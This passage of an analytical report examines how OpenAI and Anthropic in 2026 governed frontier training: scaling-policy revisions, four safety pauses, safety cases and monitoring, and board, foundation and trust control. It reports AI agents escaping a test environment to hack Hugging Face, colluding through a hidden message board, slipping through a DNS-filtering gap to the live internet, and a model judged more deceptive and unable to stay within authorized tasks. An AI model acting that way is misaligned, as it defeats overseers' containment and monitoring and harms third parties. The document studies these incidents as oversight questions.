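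People disagree about how firm Anthropic's original promise was. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee giving a personal view argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise, and that the policy clearly read as an unconditional one. The employee is right that Anthropic had left itself room to change its commitments. But most people who read the one-sentence summary would have understood it as the critic did, and Anthropic benefited from the resulting trust.

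Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month it revised its scaling policy. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change, since Anthropic had raised large sums under the old policy too. The newsletter argues more convincingly that nobody had to act in bad faith for the policy to change. If a company can revise a promise, it is most likely to do so when keeping the promise becomes expensive, which is also when the public most needs it.

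In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The company delayed its next large training run that month, and Amodei presented its measures as voluntary. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October share-sale filing that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. The delay is evidence against the broadest version of that claim, but Anthropic had made no commitment that required the delay.

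In a smaller revision in July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold for automated research would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, however much AI was contributing. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI restored it to normal, AI would have doubled the pace but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. Still, the company made the threshold harder to reach one week before July 15, a date by which METR thought the models might already have crossed it. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, which is evidence that it didn't change the definition simply to avoid doing so.

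### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

In 2026, OpenAI moved toward checking models during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which aviation and nuclear companies use to explain, with evidence, why a particular system is safe enough to operate.

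A safety case changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a test for dangerous hacking ability gives a borderline result, and researchers suspect that the model hid some of its skill. A threshold rule lets executives proceed because nobody has shown that the model crossed the line, while a strict safety case rule requires them to wait until someone shows that the model is safe.

OpenAI hasn't yet accepted the strict rule. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that companies will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. Under a looser rule, a safety case could become another report that executives approve, especially if the people who want to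 continue the run also judge whether the case is good enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a review before the model moves to the next. During research, the company keeps the model in an isolated computing environment. Before and during use by staff, the company tests whether the model follows people's intentions and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misbehavior at large scale. Covering the earlier stages corrects a weakness in policies that concentrate on release, since Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in both caused problems before customers were involved. But the reviews begin after OpenAI has bought the chips and started the research.

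### Exceptions for what rivals do

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, one that crosses the automated-research threshold, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match those competitors' safety and delay until it does.

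Suppose Anthropic and a rival both have highly capable models, and neither can show that its model is safe. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards. The policy therefore requires no delay in the situation where the public might face the greatest danger. It does require Anthropic to explain its reasoning, and to get approval from the board and the trust if it relies mainly on its rivals' behavior. If the rival had a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic would also have to make a significant effort to match it.

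OpenAI's framework has a different exception, under which the company may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent it from simply copying the least careful company, but if several companies applied the same rule, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the one below it.

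Google DeepMind also reserved some flexibility in its 2025 framework by describing some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic doubted that any company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

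### The case for discretion and the case against it

Companies have good technical reasons to avoid rigid rules. Anthropic's first policy set precise rules, and the company later admitted to several small failures in following them. It finished one set of evaluations three days late because its staff wanted to improve the tests. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated its abilities. Another set was not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required before the next danger level, because Anthropic had no way to predict such a buffer confidently.

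Determining whether a model had crossed a threshold became harder as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it wanted. Waiting for clear results is also risky, because benchmarks can detect an acceleration in progress only after it has happened. An executive with discretion can act earlier, as Anthropic did when it declared its threshold met based on forecasts.

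A precise rule can also be too lenient. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to keep its model's rate of dishonest answers below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the test could check whether xAI had met this target, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

The other argument for discretion is about competition. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is plausible, but it depends on the company being safer than its rivals, and on its rivals not slowing down when it does. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that the situation "has not yet arisen". Amodei also argues that other companies copy good safety practices to compete for staff and customers. If that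 effect is strong, a company that kept an expensive promise to stop might change its rivals' behavior, and giving up the promise in advance would waste that chance to influence them.

The argument against leaving this decision to executives' discretion is that they have the most to gain from going ahead. Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, or close personal relationships with anyone there, because it wants them to be candid. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, face no such restriction. Amodei, the chief executive, is a founder of the company, which needs much more revenue to pay for its chips. He could be sincere about safety and still find it easier to believe an argument for continuing than one for stopping.

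The executives' power to interpret the policy adds to the problem. The board and the trust must approve a report when its argument depends heavily on rivals' behavior, but the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy. An officer who honestly thought rivals were a minor part of the argument could therefore approve the report with only the chief executive's agreement. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of any risk report, but the policy doesn't require the executives to wait for the results.

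OpenAI's framework also leaves the final decision to the chief executive, who can act without the advisory group's agreement. The board can overrule the chief executive, which is an effective check if the directors learn of the decision in time and understand it well enough to object.

Anthropic and OpenAI now want rules that also bind their competitors. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model has reached a limit,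 OpenAI would use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, alongside other tests.

With natural logarithms, perplexity equals e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2.20 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9.0. Because loss is fairly predictable, executives could foresee reaching a perplexity limit when they planned the run, and perhaps when they ordered the chips. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how well they hack or deceive, particularly if one has had more reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold or what a company would have to do to pass the check.

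## When safety findings delayed a model or a training run

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work on their most advanced models four times because of safety concerns. Two of the delays followed incidents in which OpenAI's models got past the restrictions meant to contain them. Another followed poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Anthropic's delay followed no particular incident.

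| Delay | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, reported September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | About a month, until a later version came out |
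| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only the work it considered riskiest, so its executives had been approving training without important evidence about how the models behaved.

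Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold without giving an end date. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

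On the night of August 6, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

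The dates suggest that the break-in caused the training pause. On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause as if it were over, so it had probably begun by August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI paused training in response to the break-in and added restrictions because of Astra's test results. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but it is less convincing for the pause.

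OpenAI didn't say who had ordered the pause, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained to reporters that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" it understood what its increasingly capable models could do. OpenAI's new monitoring rules also let staff below the executives stop a run. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, which makes this rule stricter than most of the company's rules for executives.

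OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not publish a total. Forlini cited experts' estimates that investigating the hack probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. Idle chips could have cost much more. If the pause left 100,000 chips unused, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, OpenAI would have lost $7.2 million a day, or about $100 million in two weeks. The company probably moved some of the chips to other work, so the real loss could be much smaller.

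Monitoring uses extra compute for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimated this extra compute at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, so monitoring adds less than 20% to the compute for a whole training run. If half of a run's compute went to monitored inference, for example, monitoring would add about 10%.

OpenAI declared Astra Critical on September 1 and had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The launch therefore came no more than five weeks after the first warning. Some of that time would have gone into ordinary preparation, so the finding may have delayed Astra by much less than that.

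### The September pause

On September 9, OpenAI's policy chief wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Lehane also described new protections for Astra, including monitoring of all its actions and a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Eleven days later, an agent in training reached the public internet.

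The agent was practicing search tasks and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system for other weaknesses.

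This pause covered much more work than the one in August. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI later resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. That suggests customers could still use released models during the pause.

OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case for the training had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Executives can easily put too much trust in an argument like this because each assumption sounds reliable on its own. If an argument depends on four independent assumptions and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%.

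But the safety case also gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop. The company could no longer rely on part of its argument for continuing, even though the agent had not demonstrated a new level of dangerous ability.

OpenAI later gave the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It didn't announce that training had resumed until October 23, so people following the news could have thought the pause was three times as long. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Deciding to give the order can take much longer, because the monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes and staff then have another 30 to assess it.

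With the same illustrative 100,000 chips, 11 idle days would cost about $79 million. But OpenAI had many other uses for computing power. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan earlier that month. If some of the research chips could serve customers, the pause may have eased the shortage of computing power.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

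On September 28, before this pause had ended, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI also had to consider its unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

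Persistence makes an agent more useful because it keeps trying when its first approach fails, but the same tendency could lead it to look for ways around a security restriction. A customer watching a demonstration might see only that the new model finishes more tasks, and OpenAI needed separate tests to find out how it finished them.

Beaumont attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, but the company did not say who made the final decision. It also didn't publish a passing score, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Even so, this is the best evidence among the 2026 cases that a test result can stop a valuable product, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and was weeks from its planned release.

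The Wall Street Journal reported the delay before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes a planned publicity announcement less likely. The reported problems were also embarrassing for a company about to promote its models to developers. The timing might still suggest a publicity motive, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and Sam Altman was about to address OpenAI's annual developer conference.

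OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. By holding back GPT-6.1, OpenAI therefore gave up roughly a month of selling an improved model, though it kept selling the existing one. If GPT-6.2 built on the same work, little of OpenAI's training spending may have been wasted. The release of GPT-6.2 alone doesn't show that OpenAI had solved the problems its researchers found.

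### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said "we" had decided, but he did not describe a vote or name anyone else involved.

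Smaller-scale research continues, and customers can still use the current models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that include alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

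One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and be moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, including the staff transfers. The transfers are good evidence that the delay is more than a normal gap between runs, because moving engineers away from the next model slows work that would otherwise have continued, but they don't show that Anthropic would have started pretraining in November if it had met its safety standards.

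The delay also costs Anthropic less than one might expect from its contracts, because it owes most of the payments whether or not it trains the model. If it can serve customers with the chips reserved for pretraining, it could rent less short-term compute and even save money for a few weeks. The larger risk is that its next model will come out later than a rival's.

Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that block misuse. This pause could cost more in the short run than the training delay because it affects models that are ready or nearly ready to sell. It has no fixed end date, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month Anthropic announced the pause. Customers who want the strongest model may switch, although Anthropic can presumably still offer new models to a limited group.

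The third measure restricts Anthropic's use of its own models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The wait gives staff time to find problems before a model helps build its successor. The better the new model is than the old one, the more the wait delays research. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work staff do during the wait would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, a loss of about 2.3 days.

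### How much time the training delay gains

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI may develop, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

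A six-week delay can shrink this much because Anthropic continues other research and its competitors continue theirs. Suppose, using illustrative percentages rather than the forecasters' own, that Anthropic recovers 80% of the lost time through ongoing research and a faster schedule afterward. It then ends up 8.4 days behind. If Anthropic accounts for 30% of the industry's progress toward dangerous capabilities, the industry loses about 2.5 days. A serious commercial sacrifice can therefore have little effect on when those capabilities arrive. The effect would be larger if rivals also slowed down, or if Anthropic were so far ahead that its own progress largely determined the date.

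The benefit of the delay also depends on how much the reassigned engineers accomplish. If they find a way to prevent the theft of model weights, that protection will last long after the delay ends, but two or three extra days are worth very little if they make little progress. Amodei's essay therefore makes a better case for using the delay to fix particular problems than for using it to slow the whole industry.

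### The quality of the safety evidence

Executives need reliable evidence to decide when to end a delay. On October 20, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined some of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that people did not intend.

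METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because alignment training or safeguards would prevent it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If current models are safe mostly because of what they can't do, each gain in capability removes some of the reason for thinking they are safe. An executive could reasonably use Anthropic's report to justify keeping a current model in service, but the report gives much weaker support for training a far more capable one.

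Reassuring test results also mean little if the tests would miss the problem. Suppose executives think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a test with no false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1% if the test catches 90% of such models, but only to about 7% if it catches 30%. The chief executive may read "no evidence of danger" in both cases.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's executives had the full evidence and may have known about these weaknesses, but investors and customers reading the public report could not have. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He had proposed giving such evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check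 the company's monitoring in use instead of relying on selected examples.

Anthropic announced its delay about six weeks after METR's review, and both addressed alignment. Amodei did not give the review as his reason, and he had already called for slower progress in September. The review may have strengthened that view.

### Tests, incidents, pressure and judgment

Amodei said no incident caused the delay, and his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives some idea of what he had in mind. One of the two reasons it gives for slowing down is that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer. His decision therefore seems to have been a judgment based on a trend rather than on one alarming test. Incidents may still have influenced the standard he chose. Gangwar noted that earlier in the year, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a real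 public software library.

OpenAI's August and September pauses depended much more on specific failures. Both times, OpenAI stopped activities similar to those that had gone wrong, such as letting models execute code or use tools. This is evidence that the pauses were not mainly for publicity, because a company that only wanted good publicity would have had less reason to disrupt so much internal research.

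Public pressure was nonetheless growing. By August 10, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In early September, Fortune reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it. Siddiqui described resignations and public warnings by former researchers, and reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. This pressure probably made it easier for executives to defend a delay and may have encouraged them to announce it, but it does less to explain why they stopped particular kinds of work.

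Competitive pressure may also have been weaker than usual in November. The LessWrong commenter who defended Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI had already slowed by a similar amount that autumn because of its own safety problems. A company falls behind less by delaying a run when its main rival has just lost several weeks. But the companies announced no joint pause, and they acted at different times.

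None of these announcements mentions cancelling or reducing a long-term order for compute. Anthropic's disclosed commitments rose between its October filing and its November 10 amendment, while it was deciding to postpone pretraining or preparing to announce the delay. OpenAI's $856 billion plan dates from July, before its pauses, so it can't show how executives responded to them. The new safeguards need extra compute for monitoring, and OpenAI already lacked the capacity to accept every customer who wanted its most expensive subscription.

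The delays from the 2026 safety findings were also too short to change the case for a multi-year contract. Six weeks is about 2% of a five-year lease. Executives would probably cut an order only if a safety finding convinced them that they would need much less compute for years.

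## What boards are told and what they can refuse

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said that its board had ordered any of the 2026 delays. Directors normally have authority over a company's executives, but how much they can do with it depends on what they know and what they can vote on. A board may not hear about a large contract, training run or release in advance, and may not get to vote on it. Almost every board can dismiss the chief executive, but that is a poor substitute for information and a vote, because a director who objects to one contract without a vote on it would have to either accept it or try to remove the chief executive.

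### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI's directors could fire Sam Altman, but in November 2022 two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch only from social media. In depositions reviewed by GeekWire, McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed", and that the launch showed OpenAI's processes were inadequate for decisions that could materially affect its mission.

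Altman regarded the ChatGPT launch as a research preview and acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about it. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether the launch was important enough to tell the board about.

Altman's view was reasonable at the time, since OpenAI's staff expected few people to want the product. But if executives tell the board only about decisions they consider important, directors won't hear about the ones that executives underestimate. A rule requiring notice of every new public product would have covered ChatGPT regardless of how important anyone at OpenAI thought it was, though the directors might still have let the launch go ahead.

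Microsoft's directors were much better informed when they approved the first investment in OpenAI, because they had the memo from Kevin Scott and Amy Hood. But Scott and Hood were both arguing for the deal, so even a well-briefed board may see mainly the evidence that its executives find convincing.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint panel, called the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had offered GPT-4 in India through Bing before the panel had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the incident as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in 2023.

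On this account, Microsoft bypassed a panel it had helped run. OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft's staff, so they could only ask Altman to report such breaches promptly and to negotiate stronger terms with Microsoft, which OpenAI depended on for computing power.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, concerned Altman more directly. Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, told the court that no board could accept such conduct. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's account was true, because it was not an expert's job to decide the facts.

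OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to hurt a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Campbell also testified in OpenAI's favor that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety. The verdict was based on how late Musk had sued, so it did not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. The testimony is good evidence that directors believed Altman had misled them, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its own release rules.

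OpenAI also used McCauley's deposition. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company played recordings of her and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, to show that its leaders had believed they needed massive outside investment. A director could therefore distrust Altman and still agree with him that the company needed money. Better information would have let OpenAI's old board question particular releases, but might not have led it to spend less.

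### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 largely because they did not trust what he told them. McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Murati said under oath that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Ilya Sutskever, then a director and chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. An independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

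OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the decision last, and he was back four days later. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. By the next evening, it had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ him and anyone who followed. Satya Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion. Many employees were threatening to leave, so the directors risked being left without a staff.

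Microsoft also influenced who replaced the departing directors, although it had no seat on the board. When Altman texted its executives about candidates, Nadella answered "No" to one and Scott gave another a "strong no". GeekWire likens this to a "shadow veto". But the economist Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let him decide Altman's future.

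### Microsoft's approval rights

Microsoft had a formal veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed a majority vote of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so none of these decisions could pass without its approval.

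These rights did not give Microsoft a vote on OpenAI's releases, its training runs or its choice of chief executive. Michael Wetter of Microsoft testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board. Microsoft's practical influence over training came from supplying the chips.

Microsoft's veto became important in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to convert its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required OpenAI to complete the conversion by the end of the year, which it couldn't do without Microsoft's approval. Microsoft could therefore hold up the money OpenAI needed without voting on individual purchases of computing power.

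Microsoft and OpenAI first had to agree on what OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's bankers estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, and OpenAI's estimated $353 billion. Microsoft ended up with 27% of the company and rights to its technology through 2032. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, which had let it claim that business ahead of other suppliers. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division. The timing suggests that Microsoft's contract rights had limited where OpenAI could buy computing power. OpenAI's own directors are not known to have imposed such a limit.

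### OpenAI's board, foundation and safety committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the commercial company, but it can appoint and remove every director under a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

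The committee's power is a substantial improvement on 2022, when nobody had to tell the directors about a release. But Altman, or someone he names, still makes the initial decision that a model is safe enough, so the committee can intervene only if it learns about a problem in time. Its explicit power to stop a model also concerns release, and by then OpenAI has already bought the chips and usually finished the training run. If the foundation wanted to prevent a purchase, it would have to work through the commercial board, whose directors it could replace if they refused.

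Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would often be reviewing decisions they had helped make. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. He can hear about a contract before the company signs it, which Toner and McCauley could not count on, and he can raise it with the foundation.

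The foundation also has a financial reason not to intervene. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, which would make the foundation's 26% stake worth about $220 billion. Directors who halted an important product would reduce the money available for the foundation's charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 agreement gives stronger protection than earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" because so many directors serve on both boards.

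An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the terms of the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Shareholders as a whole elect the other three, but the founders hold a majority because their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares the company sells. That share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how to vote the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

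The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Anthropic must therefore have about 17 billion shares, and the seven founders own roughly a tenth of them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. At the offering price of $83, each would still have about $4 billion of stock.

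Founder control has limits. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, only about a third of the directors would come up for election each year, which would slow any takeover of the board by outside investors.

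Accounts differ on how directly the trust can intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing rules out any authority for the trust over daily management or strategy. Both can be right if the trust acts mainly through the directors it chooses. The trust also has some narrower powers, such as approving certain risk reports under the scaling policy, and Anthropic must notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

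Shortly before Anthropic went public, an empty seat left the trust without a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a user of the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of October 7. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and had left its fourth seat empty since a resignation in May. The other directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken a three-to-three tie, so the trust's three directors couldn't have blocked a compute contract without Razavi's support. With all seven seats filled, four directors chosen by the trust could block one on their own.

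Those four could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could still keep him on the board by electing him to one of the three other seats. A dismissal could lead to a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI. Employees have their own class of shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is strongest when the founders disagree among themselves or have lost the staff's support.

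The people who run the trust therefore matter a great deal. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Anthropic says the trustees' expertise includes AI safety. The four in place in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from investors but leaves few outsiders able to correct a poor choice.

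The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model. Under the scaling policy, the board normally hears about that decision after it is made. Directors could demand a vote, but they would first need to know enough about the planned release to ask for one.

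### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

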